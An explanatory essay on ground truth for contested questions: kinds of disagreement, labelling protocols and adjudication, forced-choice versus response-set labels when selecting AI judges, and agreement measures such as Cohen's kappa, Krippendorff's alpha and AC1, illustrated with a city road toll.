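# Ground truth and calibration for contested questions: collecting human labels and testing agreement scores against correctness

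## Contested questions and the kinds of ground truth

Ground truth is the set of answers against which researchers check a label, measurement or prediction. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) recount in *Position* that remote-sensing researchers have used the term since the 1960s, often for measurements made on the ground rather than read from an image taken far above. In machine learning, the answers usually come from people. Someone asks several people the same question, combines their answers, and treats the result as the truth that a system should reproduce.

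On many questions, though, careful people give different answers, and there is no answer key. Having no answer key is close to normal. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that nobody would need to collect labels if the truth were available for every case.

An item is one question, claim or output given to raters. A rater is a person or an AI model that answers, and a label is the answer (many papers say "annotator" and "annotation"). Agreement is how much the raters' labels for an item match one another. Correctness is whether a label matches the right answer, where there is one. A contested question is one on which competent, careful raters give different answers.

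### Four statements about a road toll

Suppose a city charges drivers a toll to enter its centre, and ten raters label each of four statements about the toll true or false.

| | Statement | "True" | "False" | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last year the toll brought in more money than it cost to run. | 9 | 1 | True, according to the city's audited accounts |
| 2 | Last year most of the toll's revenue went to road repairs. | 9 | 1 | False: the same accounts show that most of it went to buses |
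| 3 | The toll has reduced traffic. | 5 | 5 | Depends on what "traffic" means |
| 4 | The toll is fair. | 6 | 4 | No record settles it |

Statements 1 and 2 illustrate the central problem, because nine in ten raters call each of them true and one of the two is false. An agreement score measures how far several raters' answers to an item agree. If it uses only the counts, it must be the same for both statements, whatever its formula. The statements differ in whether the accounts support them, and the raters did not see the accounts. Perhaps the nine who were wrong about road repairs had all read the same announcement from the day the toll opened, which promised the money to the roads. Whether agreement is evidence of truth depends a good deal on how the raters came to their answers.

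Social scientists distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or another rater makes it. Validity is how well it captures what it is meant to capture. If another ten residents were asked about road repairs, they might well split nine to one again, and the result would be reliable but still false. Harvey and colleagues write that raters can agree with one another while misinterpreting a concept in the same systematic way or following an unclear instruction identically.

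Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so it has to be measured against a specified target. Suppose a program assigns "90%" to every statement in many pairs like 1 and 2. The program is well calibrated if the target is what a randomly chosen rater will say, but badly overconfident if the target is whether the statement is true, because only half of the statements are.

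### Facts, wording and values

Some contested questions have an answer that does not depend on what any rater thinks, even though people dispute it or nobody knows it yet. Statements 1 and 2 are examples, as is the question of whether the toll will have paid for itself in ten years. More evidence would settle all three, even if that evidence is not available today.

Other questions divide people because the wording allows several readings. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when the parties agree on the relevant facts and differ only over the language for describing them. In William James's well-known example, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. Statement 3 works the same way. Raters who take "traffic" to mean the number of cars entering the centre say that it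 fell, while those who take it to mean time lost in queues say that it did not, though both groups could accept all the same figures. Specialists can also differ in this way. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) found that the standard tests of whether a program can tell which expressions in a text refer to the same thing rest on competing definitions of that phrase, so a program's score depends partly on whether it follows the test-maker's definition.

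Other questions depend on values. Two raters may know all the facts about the toll and mean the same thing by "fair", but still disagree about whether the toll is fair. One gives most weight to the fact that people who crowd the roads now pay for it, and the other to the larger share the toll takes from a low wage.

The boundaries between these kinds of question are not sharp. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, say the room for personal difference is fairly small on matters of fact but grows quickly once opinions, values and sentiments are involved. Statement 4 is also partly factual, since some of the ten might change their answer if they learned who drives into the centre. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, thinks a single ground truth makes sense for a question such as "Does this image contain a bird?" but often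 not for "Is this comment toxic?" Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. "Variation" seems right for statement 3, but it would be misleading for statement 2, where the nine and the one cannot both be correct.

It is hard to tell the kind of question from the labels alone, because a five-to-five split looks much like a six-to-four split. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes the attempt as circular, since people take varied labels as a sign that a question is subjective, then use that subjectivity to decide how much of the variation is legitimate.

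One approach is to change the labeling conditions and see whether the labels change. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested this on two tasks, rating the similarity of two words and the toxicity of online comments. Its rating tool separately measured how unsure each rater was (ambiguity) and how far raters differed from one another (disagreement). Among the tenth of items with the most ambiguity, extra context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Among the tenth with the most disagreement, guidelines developed through a group discussion reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Giving context on every item, including those that didn't need it, slightly increased disagreement. Ambiguity and disagreement therefore respond to different treatments, although most of the uncertainty remained after either one.

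### Why raters disagree

Rater error is the most familiar cause. The person who called statement 1 false may have been tired or ticked the wrong box. Such slips are common enough to matter. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reports a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) that raters were inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of that inconsistency will be people wavering over borderline items rather than making mistakes.

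An ambiguous item does not contain enough information for anyone to be sure what it means. "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" leaves open which of the two can talk, and a comment without the conversation around it may be an insult or a joke between friends. A task is unclear when its instructions are inadequate. For example, nobody told the ten raters what "traffic" covers. Response options can also produce disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI models that rate other models' output, separates out the variation that arises when a rater finds two answers reasonable but the form accepts only one. A rater who sees both meanings of "traffic" has to pick one, and the label then looks like a firm opinion.

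What remains is real difference of view, as over fairness. Harvey and colleagues add a source that has become more pressing with AI raters: the wrong kind of rater. If a study is meant to find out what people prefer, labels from a model are the wrong data, however sensible each one looks. (They also use the words differently from most authors, keeping "ambiguity" for unclear instructions and calling an item with too little information "impossible".)

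The remedy for low agreement depends on its cause. Harvey and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that managers of labelling projects often treated all low agreement as error, rejected large numbers of raters' work and declined to pay for it. If the instructions caused the disagreement, the next group of raters will disagree in the same way.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that, in two datasets recording which AI answers people prefer, over 30% of examples contain disagreement and fewer than 25% of those cases are pure error. Any estimate of how much disagreement is error depends on where someone draws the line between a mistake and a defensible answer.

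Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, show how much depends on that line. They suppose that behind each label there is a hidden tendency to answer correctly, which is a sum:

Y = μ + β + ρ + σ

Here μ is the item's true label, β is the item's difficulty or ambiguity, ρ is the rater's lasting habits and expertise, and σ is temporary circumstances such as fatigue. A statistical curve converts the sum into the probability that the rater gives the correct label. For questions where people may hold different but defensible answers, the researchers replace μ with μ + δ, where δ is one rater's stable departure from the common reading. A label is then an error only when it fails to express that rater's own true answer.

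Chew and colleagues compared two definitions of labeling error on 500 pairs of sentences. Four raters had said whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had written down their reasons. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing whose they were. When any departure from the consensus counted as an error, error rates varied mostly between items (a variance of 0.55, against 0.09 between raters). When a label counted as an error only if the person who gave it later rejected it, error rates varied almost entirely between raters (1.41, against practically zero between items). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error of other items by the consensus standard, but roughly a third lower odds by the raters' own standard.

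The researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels, so some of that ninefold gap follows from how they defined ambiguity. Four raters are also few for estimating how much raters differ. Still, the same labels look like either mistakes on hard items or faithful reports of different readings, depending on the standard.

### What "ground truth" can refer to

Radiopaedia, a reference site for radiologists, defines ground truth as data "assumed to be correct". People use the term for at least four things, each of which can be wrong in a different way.

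A verified answer comes from something other than raters' opinions, such as a biopsy, a later outcome or a proof. For statements 1 and 2, it comes from the audited accounts. Verified answers can also be wrong, because a biopsy needle can miss the tumour or a clerk can record spending on a bus lane as road repair. In *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, Foody simulated this problem for maps made from satellite images and found that an imperfect reference can make a method's apparent accuracy differ greatly from its real accuracy.

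An adjudicated label is one that raters agree on through discussion, or that a senior rater decides, after everyone has labelled independently. Adjudication can catch careless errors, but the resulting label can also reflect the view of whoever argued most confidently, or a mistake that the whole profession shares.

A voted label is the answer most raters gave. It is false for statement 2, and statement 3 has none because the vote is tied. Xu and Jurgens note that voting is also weak on complex tasks, where the real experts may be in the minority. Researchers sometimes call a voted label "silver" and keep "gold" for labels they treat as the truth, often those of experts, but they use the terms loosely, and readers can tell little from "gold" alone about where an answer came from.

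A label distribution is the share of raters who choose each answer. If six of ten raters call a city's toll fair, the distribution is 60% "fair" and 40% "not fair". It doesn't measure whether the toll is fair, so it can't be wrong about that, but it can be a poor estimate of public opinion. If all ten raters commute by car, it describes car commuters. Even with a random sample, six out of ten is compatible with anything from about 31% to 83% of the city thinking the toll is fair.

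A single organisation may use several kinds of ground truth at once. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed managers in a hospital's radiology department as they tested five AI tools. For a tool that estimates bone age, the reference was the average of two senior radiologists' independent readings. For chest X-rays, it was the consensus of two specialists, and the managers also reclassified an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal". For brain tumours, it was one senior neuroradiologist's outlines. For the two breast-cancer tools, it was one radiologist's judgement in most cases, with pathology results or a three-month follow-up where these existed. Many of the results conflicted with the accuracy the developers had reported. One manager wondered whether the hospital's standards differed slightly from those behind the tool. Nobody could tell this from an accuracy figure alone,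 because it does not show which kind of ground truth the developers used.

### Constructed, and still answerable to the world

Högberg and colleagues conclude from cases like this that people construct every ground truth. Someone chooses the instrument, the categories, the labellers and the rule for combining their answers, and different choices would have produced a different ground truth. They apply the argument to direct measurement as well as to expert opinion, crowds and synthetic data. One team catalogued "fresh" impact craters on Mars and counted a crater as fresh only if they had one image from before it appeared and another from after. A second team trained a model to sort the Martian surface into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. When they regrouped the same pixels into 5 broader types and trained again, they got 92%. Högberg and colleagues say the right ground truth depends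 on what a mission planner needs to know.

This is hard to dispute as a description of how datasets come about, but a constructed truth can still be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* treat it as undisputed that the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit rests on human consensus and not on any fact about nature. Switching scales still doesn't change a patient's temperature. People choose the question and the units, but the answer then depends partly on the world.

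The crater example supports this reply. Högberg and colleagues say that the catalogue probably has some "genuinely fresh" craters labelled as not fresh, because no earlier image existed. That remark makes sense only if a crater's age is distinct from its label. People can also sometimes recognise that a label is wrong without knowing the right one. Harvey and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a tree labelled "strawberry", which is wrong whatever the tree's species.

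The reply applies to some of the toll statements better than others. Accountants chose what to count as a running cost and when the year ends, but given those choices, the nine raters were right about the surplus and wrong about the road repairs. Once someone chooses a meaning for "traffic", the counts or the queue times determine whether that statement is true. Most of the dispute over "fair" is about what would count as fair. Whether there is also a fact about fairness for the raters to get right or wrong is a question for moral philosophy, and a six-to-four vote does not help answer it.

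## How human labels are collected

A labelling protocol is a plan for who labels the items, what they read beforehand, what form their answers take and what happens when they disagree. Researchers make most of these choices before labelling starts, and bad ones are hard to fix afterwards. For example, if ten raters aren't told what "traffic" means, nobody can calculate later which of them took it to mean queues.

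### Choosing the raters

The right raters depend on the question. To check whether the toll's revenue went to road repairs, a researcher needs people who can read accounts, and it hardly matters where they live. To learn what share of residents think the toll is fair, the researcher needs a sample of residents, including those who never drive. Transport economists would be the wrong panel for that question, however good their judgement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) treats raters as a draw from a specific population, such as a product's users in one region, women over 45 or licensed radiologists.

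Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021), in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, say that some language tasks need only native speakers, not specialists. They are more doubtful about crowdsourcing platforms, because their method needs raters who can discuss their disagreements. The protocol should also specify how many people label each item and whether they may look things up. More raters give a more precise estimate of how the labels split, and looking things up can change raters' answers.

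It helps to have different people write and apply the categories, because this will show if the categories make sense only to those who wrote them. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether chatbots' replies to people seeking mental-health support helped them think for themselves or did the thinking for them. Three clinical experts wrote a scheme of 20 categories. Seven reviewers training in clinical graduate programmes then applied the scheme and could not alter it.

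### Two kinds of guidelines

Oortwijn and colleagues say raters need a question, instructions for answering it and definitions of its main terms. The instructions and definitions can improve as the work goes on, but the question has to stay fixed, because changing it means starting the labelling again.

Researchers call labeling guidelines prescriptive when raters must apply a stated rule even if they disagree with it, and descriptive when raters should give their own opinion.

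Oortwijn and colleagues argue strongly for prescriptive guidelines. They hold that disagreement is a sign of a badly designed or described task, unless the aim is to draw out different viewpoints. In one dataset they discuss, raters had to say how many missiles explode, and the answers included "some", "most" and "all". Those who answered "some" were probably counting missiles that do go off, while the others were thinking of what missiles are able to do. The guidelines should have specified which meaning to use. Even then, raters may be unsure how to treat a faulty missile, which is built to explode but can't. The researchers expect guidelines to need several rounds of such clarification.

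The claim that the toll has reduced traffic can be handled the same way. If the guidelines define traffic as the number of vehicles entering the centre on weekdays, most of the disagreement should disappear, and counts at the boundary can show who is right. For the claim about road repairs, the guidelines should define what counts as a repair, and the answer should come from the accounts.

Fairness is harder. If guidelines defined a fair charge as one that takes the same share of every driver's income, raters would probably agree that the toll is unfair, since a flat charge takes a larger share of a low wage. But they would have answered a question about shares of income, so reporting that raters agree the toll is unfair would be misleading. Someone who wants to know what residents think needs descriptive guidelines and should expect the answers to vary.

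What raters should be asked to do depends on the purpose of the labels as well as the question. A website that removes comments under its own written rules should ask raters to apply those rules, even ones they find silly. To learn which comments drive readers away, it should ask readers how the comments strike them. The worst case is a guideline that doesn't specify which task is meant, because some raters may then apply the rules while others give their opinion, and nobody can tell what a split vote means.

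### Piloting, labelling and relabelling

A pilot is a trial of the guidelines on a small set of items. Oortwijn and colleagues describe a project that could have benefited from one. Its raters read articles in a journal of the history of philosophy and answered questions about each article's method, including whether it made a "wide-scope" claim, meaning one that spans several decades, periods or movements. The raters had not agreed in advance on what counted as wide. Their overall agreement was about 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was about 0.45 on the two questions about wide-scope claims.

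The raters discovered the problem only when they met to discuss their differences. They could settle each disputed article, but the articles they had agreed on were now in doubt too, because two raters may give the same label while applying different definitions. Oortwijn and colleagues conclude that such a team has to recheck all its labels.

Badawi and colleagues ran their trial at the start. Seven reviewers independently labelled a shared practice set, discussed their disagreements in a workshop, and then labelled independently again. Three experts labelled the same items to set the standard. The reviewers the researchers kept matched that standard 78.8% of the time, though a neighbouring score could count as a match in six of the 20 categories. This figure measures how well the reviewers learned the experts' scheme, not whether the experts were right. A second round is more informative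 when it uses new items, because reviewers may remember what the workshop decided about the old ones.

Raters should work alone in the main round. Oortwijn and colleagues make this a general rule so that raters do not influence one another's scores. If ten people have seen the first person's answer, their answers are not ten separate pieces of evidence. Researchers often mix in a few seed questions with known answers to check that raters are paying attention.

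Asking raters for reasons is worth the time because a reason can show how the rater interpreted the claim. If a rater marks "the toll has reduced traffic" as false and writes "the queues are as long as ever", we can see that they took "traffic" to mean congestion. Reasons can be brief. Badawi and colleagues had their reviewers highlight the words in a chatbot's reply that supported each score, which lets others check whether the score is based on something in the text.

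Confidence ratings are also useful, but only if the form specifies what the confidence is about. "I am 80% sure" might mean that the statement is probably true, or that most people would give the same answer. A rater could be 90% sure that others will call the statement about road repairs true while privately thinking it is false. Confidence also doesn't show whether the rater thinks a question has one answer, since someone can be quite certain that two answers are equally acceptable.

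Finally, some raters should label some items twice, far enough apart to have forgotten their first answers. Without repeats, a researcher can't tell one rater's careless slip from a lasting difference between two raters. In the history-of-philosophy project, Oortwijn and colleagues traced 62% of the disagreements to individual raters treating similar cases inconsistently. Another 21% came from unclear instructions, 10% from differences in background knowledge and 7% from simple mistakes. None came from different interpretations of the same passage. This was one small project with academic raters and mostly straightforward questions, and a study of fairness would surely have different results. Still, a researcher who saw only the conflicting labels might have mistaken them for differences of opinion.

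### Adjudication

Once the independent labels are in, the researchers compare them and decide what to do about the conflicts. Oortwijn and colleagues object to the easy course of throwing out the disputed items. The finished dataset then gives no answer on exactly the items where one was hardest to find, and any flaw in the instructions stays hidden. They propose finding the cause of each disagreement first, because the remedy depends on it:

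| Cause of the disagreement | What the raters do |
|---|---|
| The question or instructions are unclear | Rewrite the instructions or definitions and, if the change is large, label everything again |
| Raters differ in background knowledge | Return to the definitions and agree on how broad each one is |
| One rater has treated like cases differently | That rater looks again and decides which label to keep |
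| Raters read the same passage differently | Each gives reasons, and they see whether one reading persuades everyone |
| Someone has slipped | Point it out and correct it |

One example of the method is a project on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Raters scored paragraphs of Quine's work 1, 0 or −1 according to how much evidence each contained about his theory of knowledge. Agreement before discussion was about 0.65. In some of the disputed paragraphs, Quine was only describing other philosophers' views, so the raters added a rule that such paragraphs score −1. The raters had also understood the phrase "first philosophy" differently. They settled on a description of it, relabelled the paragraphs containing it, and agreed on all of them. Their final agreement was 1.

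The procedure continues until the raters agree or give up, so it succeeds only when agreement reaches 1, and that figure is little evidence that the labels are right. The 0.65 is better evidence of how clear the task was to begin with.

When annotators still disagree after discussion, a common solution is to let a senior person decide or to take a vote. Oortwijn and colleagues describe both as appointing a "dictator" and strongly advise against it, because a forced decision hides the flaw that caused the dispute. They prefer to publish the dataset with the unresolved cases marked.

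Discussion ought to work best when one rater has noticed something the others missed. Suppose three people check the toll's accounts, and only one sees a footnote showing that money was moved from road repairs to buses. The other two would outvote that rater, but in a discussion the rater can show them the footnote. Similarly, a doctor who spots a small sign of disease in an image can point it out to two colleagues who passed the image as normal.

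To find out how much discussion adds, a researcher should compare the discussed answers with a vote among the same people. If specialists discuss and generalists vote, any difference in their answers may come from the specialists' training.

Discussion can also produce agreement through conformity. People give way to a senior colleague, a confident speaker or the majority, and the adjudicated label looks the same as if an argument had persuaded them. In one of the Quine disputes, one rater scored a paragraph 1 and the other two scored it 0. The first rater explained that the paragraph seemed to defend a view that Quine mentions, but after discussion accepted that the text did not clearly show this. The majority's reading may well have been better, but a record of the outcome can't show whether the first rater accepted it because of the reasons given or because the other two agreed.

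Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping the independent labels, having everyone write down their reasons before anyone speaks, and asking for a private label again at the end. If raters often return to their first answers in private, the discussion produced little real agreement. There is less reason to seek consensus on questions of value. Discussing who drives into the centre may correct some false beliefs behind the six-to-four vote on fairness, but pressing the four to join the six would erase the disagreement that the researcher set out to record.

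### One answer or every reasonable answer

The question format also affects the labels. Most rating forms use forced choice, in which the rater picks one option. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater ticks every option that seems reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues use both formats in one task, which asks whether a reply in a conversation is understandable. The forced-choice instruction is "Select ONE option that best applies", and the response-set instruction is "Select ALL options that could reasonably apply".

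An extra option such as "ambiguous" is a compromise between making raters choose one label and letting them tick every label they would accept (a response set). Oortwijn and colleagues recommend adding one, provided raters say where the ambiguity lies, so that the option does not hide unclear instructions. If the only labels are "yes" and "no", choosing "ambiguous" gives much the same information as ticking both, but with five labels, a response set also shows which ones the rater would accept.

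Guerdan and colleagues describe how a rater's view turns into a forced choice with a short equation:

O = F(Eθ)

A yes/no question has three possible response sets: "yes" only, "no" only, and both. A rater's view is the response set they would consistently give when answering carefully, and θ is the share of raters who hold each view. The error table E gives the probability that a rater with one view reports another, for example by overlooking a second reading. The choice table F gives the probability that a rater who reports a certain response set picks each option when allowed only one. The result, O, is the share of raters who pick each option.

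Suppose researchers in two cities ask residents whether the local toll has reduced traffic. For simplicity, assume nobody makes errors, so E changes nothing. Residents who find both answers reasonable toss a coin to choose.

| | "Yes" only | "No" only | Both reasonable | Forced choice: "yes" | Response set includes "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| City B | 20% | 20% | 60% | 50% | 80% |

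For City B, the forced-choice share of "yes" is all of the 20% who accept only "yes", none of the 20% who accept only "no", and half of the 60% who accept both:

(1 × 0.2) + (0 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5

Forced-choice questions can produce identical results in two cities where people hold different views. Suppose City A has two camps that reject each other's answer, while most people in City B think the answer depends on what the question means.

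Error would shift the numbers a little. If one in ten of City B's "both" group overlooked the second reading and reported only "yes", the reported views would be 26% "yes", 20% "no" and 54% "both", and the forced-choice share of "yes" would rise from 50% to 53%. How people break ties can matter far more. If everyone in the "both" group chose "no" when forced, the share of "yes" would fall from 50% to 20%, though nobody's view had changed.

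Asking more people does not help. A forced yes/no question yields one number, the share who say "yes", while describing the views takes two, because the third share is whatever remains. Guerdan and colleagues prove the general result. Even with no errors, forced choices reveal the underlying views only if the task is fully specified, meaning that no rater would find more than one option reasonable. (Someone who already knew how people break ties could work back from the forced choices, but that usually means asking some of them for response sets.)

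The model simplifies by applying the same E and F to everyone who rates an item, so it cannot represent a case where drivers break ties towards "no" and cyclists break them towards "yes". It also covers only questions with a fixed list of options.

### What forced choice does to the selection of AI judges

Guerdan and colleagues developed the model for the problem of choosing AI judges, which companies increasingly use to rate other AI models' output. Companies usually choose a judge by collecting forced-choice labels from people, taking the majority answer on each item, and picking the AI model that matches those answers most often.

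This can go wrong if people and models break ties differently. The following case, adapted from one Guerdan and colleagues constructed, compares two judges with a group of people on a single yes/no item. Each judge's percentages come from asking it the same question many times.

| | "Yes" only | "No" only | Both reasonable | When both seem reasonable | Forced choice: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
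| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | Choose "no" | 40% |
| Judge 1 | 0% | 60% | 40% | Chooses "yes" | 40% |
| Judge 2 | 40% | 50% | 10% | Chooses "yes" | 50% |

Judge 1 reproduces the people's forced choices exactly, but its pattern of response sets is quite different from theirs. Judge 2 has the same pattern of response sets as the people but looks worse because it breaks ties the other way. Comparing whole distributions of forced choices is more careful than comparing majority answers, but it still favours Judge 1.

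The researchers then tested nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. Selecting a judge by forced-choice labels gave results as much as 31% worse than selecting one by response sets (34% in an earlier version of the paper). In an example from the first author's GitHub guide to the study's software, the forced-choice method ranked the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth.

"Worse" here means worse for the judge's eventual task, such as deciding which comments to filter out. The researchers count a comment as toxic if the share of people who would include "toxic" in their response sets exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60% and people's views of a comment divide like those in City B. Then 80% find "toxic" reasonable, so the comment should be filtered out, but only 50% pick it under forced choice, so it stays. Barring errors, the forced-choice share can't exceed the response-set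 share, because anyone who picks "toxic" also finds it reasonable. Forced choice therefore tends to undercount toxic comments by this standard.

The standard somewhat favors response sets, since it defines the right decision in terms of them. Someone who only wants to predict which label people will choose has no reason to switch to response sets. For a filter, though, it seems sensible to ask how many people could reasonably object to a comment, and forced choice doesn't measure that.

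Existing datasets seldom contain response sets, in which each person marks every answer they consider reasonable. One of the researchers' tasks used Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity under forced choice. The usable data had three categories: very toxic, toxic, and "not toxic or hard to say". The last category combines people who saw nothing wrong with people who could not decide. The researchers had to assume how many people in that category would have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer, and they tried several values.

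The assumption greatly affected how often the judges agreed with people. An earlier version of the study compared five judges on this task. If nobody in the mixed category would have accepted "toxic", Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same filtering decision as people on 61% of comments and Mistral Small did so on only 6%. If 40% of that category would have accepted it, Sonnet's figure fell to 42% and Mistral Small's rose to 100%. Sonnet was the best match to the majority votes in both cases, because the forced-choice labels were the same.

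Guerdan and colleagues simulated 50 judges whose views differed to varying degrees from those of a simulated group of people, and had each judge rate 100 items. When the task was fully specified, or when people and judges broke ties in the same direction, every measure of agreement worked about equally well for choosing a judge. When people and judges broke ties in opposite directions, the usual method, choosing the judge that best matched the majority answers, worked badly. One label per item on a fully specified task was as useful as three on a vague one. Rater error affected the choice of judge less than tie-breaking did, partly because only the people made errors in the simulation and every judge was compared with the same flawed labels. Errors did distort estimates of how common toxic comments were, especially when the errors leaned towards one answer.

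A team that already has a forced-choice dataset does not need to relabel all of it. According to lguerdan, about 100 items labelled in both forced-choice and response-set formats are enough to estimate reasonably well how people break ties, and then to reconstruct the missing response sets.

Raters may find response sets easier on a yes/no question, because they don't have to choose when both answers seem equally good. Response sets probably take longer when there are many options, because raters have to consider each one. They can also be hard to interpret on questions of fact. A rater who ticks both "true" and "false" for the claim that the toll covered its running costs may think the answer depends on what counts as a cost, or may not know what the accounts say. The form should let raters say which. If they are unsure of the facts, the researcher will learn more by asking them how likely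 the claim is to be true than by letting them tick both answers.

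## Measuring how far raters agree

Researchers who collect several labels per item usually report one number for how far the raters agree. The simplest is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. If two people label 100 statements about the toll and give the same label to 90 of them, their percent agreement is 90%.

Percent agreement is hard to compare between studies because raters sometimes match by chance, and how often they do depends on the task. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two people choosing at random match half the time with two labels but only a third of the time with three. Chance matches are also more common when one label is used much more than the others. Most other measures are therefore designed to correct for chance agreement.

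### Kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is for two raters who choose among unordered categories:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement we would expect if each rater assigned labels at random, in the proportions that rater actually used. Kappa is therefore the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative if the raters agree less often than they would by chance.

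Fleiss's kappa uses the same formula for any fixed number of raters per item. Po is now the share of matching pairs of raters on each item, averaged over all items. Ten raters form 45 pairs, so if nine call a statement true and one calls it false, 36 pairs match and agreement on that statement is 36/45, or 0.8. Pe comes from everyone's labels pooled together. If 70% of all labels are "true", it is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. (Despite the name, this measure extends Scott's pi, an older one that also pools the labels. Cohen's kappa keeps the two raters' proportions separate.)

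Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between labels of the same item, and De is the average disagreement between labels drawn from anywhere in the data set. The researcher chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. With unordered categories, all mismatches usually count the same, and alpha nearly equals Fleiss's kappa. With numerical ratings, researchers usually square the difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed alpha as the standard because it works with any number of raters, any type of scale and missing labels. This flexibility also means that different ways of weighting disagreement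 give different alphas for the same labels.

| Measure | Raters | Labels it suits | Allows missing labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two | Any categories | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Unordered categories (a weighted version handles ordered ones) | No |
| Fleiss's kappa | Two or more, the same number per item | Unordered categories | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Categories, ranks, numbers or sets of labels | Yes |

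### Two data sets with 90% agreement

Suppose raters A and B answer yes or no on 100 items, and then on another 100.

| | Both "yes" | Both "no" | Only A "yes" | Only B "yes" | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Set 2 | 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 90% | −0.05 |

In set 1, each rater says "yes" to half the items:

Pe = (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so κ = (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.80

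In set 2, each rater says "yes" to 95 of the 100:

Pe = (0.95 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.905, so κ = (0.9 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

Two people saying "yes" at random 95% of the time would match slightly more often than A and B did.

Artstein and Poesio derive a formula that makes the difference easier to see. When both raters say "no" equally often, kappa equals the share of A's "no" items that B also answers "no", minus the share of A's "yes" items that B answers "no". For set 1, that is 45/50 − 5/50 = 0.80. For set 2, it is 0/5 − 5/95, or about −0.05. A "no" from A is a strong sign that B will also say "no" in set 1, but not in set 2.

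Real data can look much like set 2. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions and answers in Bangla, had two raters who each approved 95% of the pairs they checked. They agreed on 90.4% of the pairs, but kappa was −0.011.

### Is the low kappa a mistake?

Kappa can be low even when percent agreement is high. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this as a paradox in 1990, and many researchers regard it as a defect in kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls this result "highly contradictory" in the case of a rare disease.

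*High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that the statistician Kilem Gwet traced the problem to kappa's formula for expected agreement. His criticism has some merit, because the formula works as if raters guessed "yes" 95% of the time, when careful raters may say "yes" to 95% of items because that is the right answer. Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps the form of kappa but sets expected agreement (Pe) for two labels at 2p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of "yes". This value never exceeds 0.5, and it shrinks as the split between labels becomes more uneven. Another alternative, PABAK, fixes Pe at 0.5 for two labels.

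| | Kappa | AC1 | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Set 2 | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Two raters saying "yes" at random 95% of the time (expected values) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The bottom row shows a serious problem with the alternatives. Menzner and Leidner (2026) note in *Multi-Label Agreement* that AC1 and PABAK can be positive even when raters label at random from the same lopsided distribution. If two people each rolled a twenty-sided die for every item and said "no" only on a 1, their expected AC1 would be 0.90, even if they hadn't read any of the items.

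Artstein and Poesio think kappa's low value is right. They argue that reliable raters must be able to tell the categories apart, so when one category is rare, the test is whether raters agree on the rare one. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared the stages at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed in 7,763 commercial recommendation cases. The stages matched in 95.1% of cases, but chance alone would have produced 93.0%, because nearly all failures came at the first stage. The paper also favors kappa, treating the resulting value of 0.29 as less misleading than the raw percentage.

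Kappa seems to be the better measure of whether the raters can recognise a "no", but a kappa near zero in set 2 doesn't show that they can't. Krippendorff advises using a sample in which chance would produce at least five agreements on each category. In set 2, chance would produce 0.05 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.25 agreements on "no", and reaching five would take 2,000 items. The data are a poor test of the rare label whichever formula is used.

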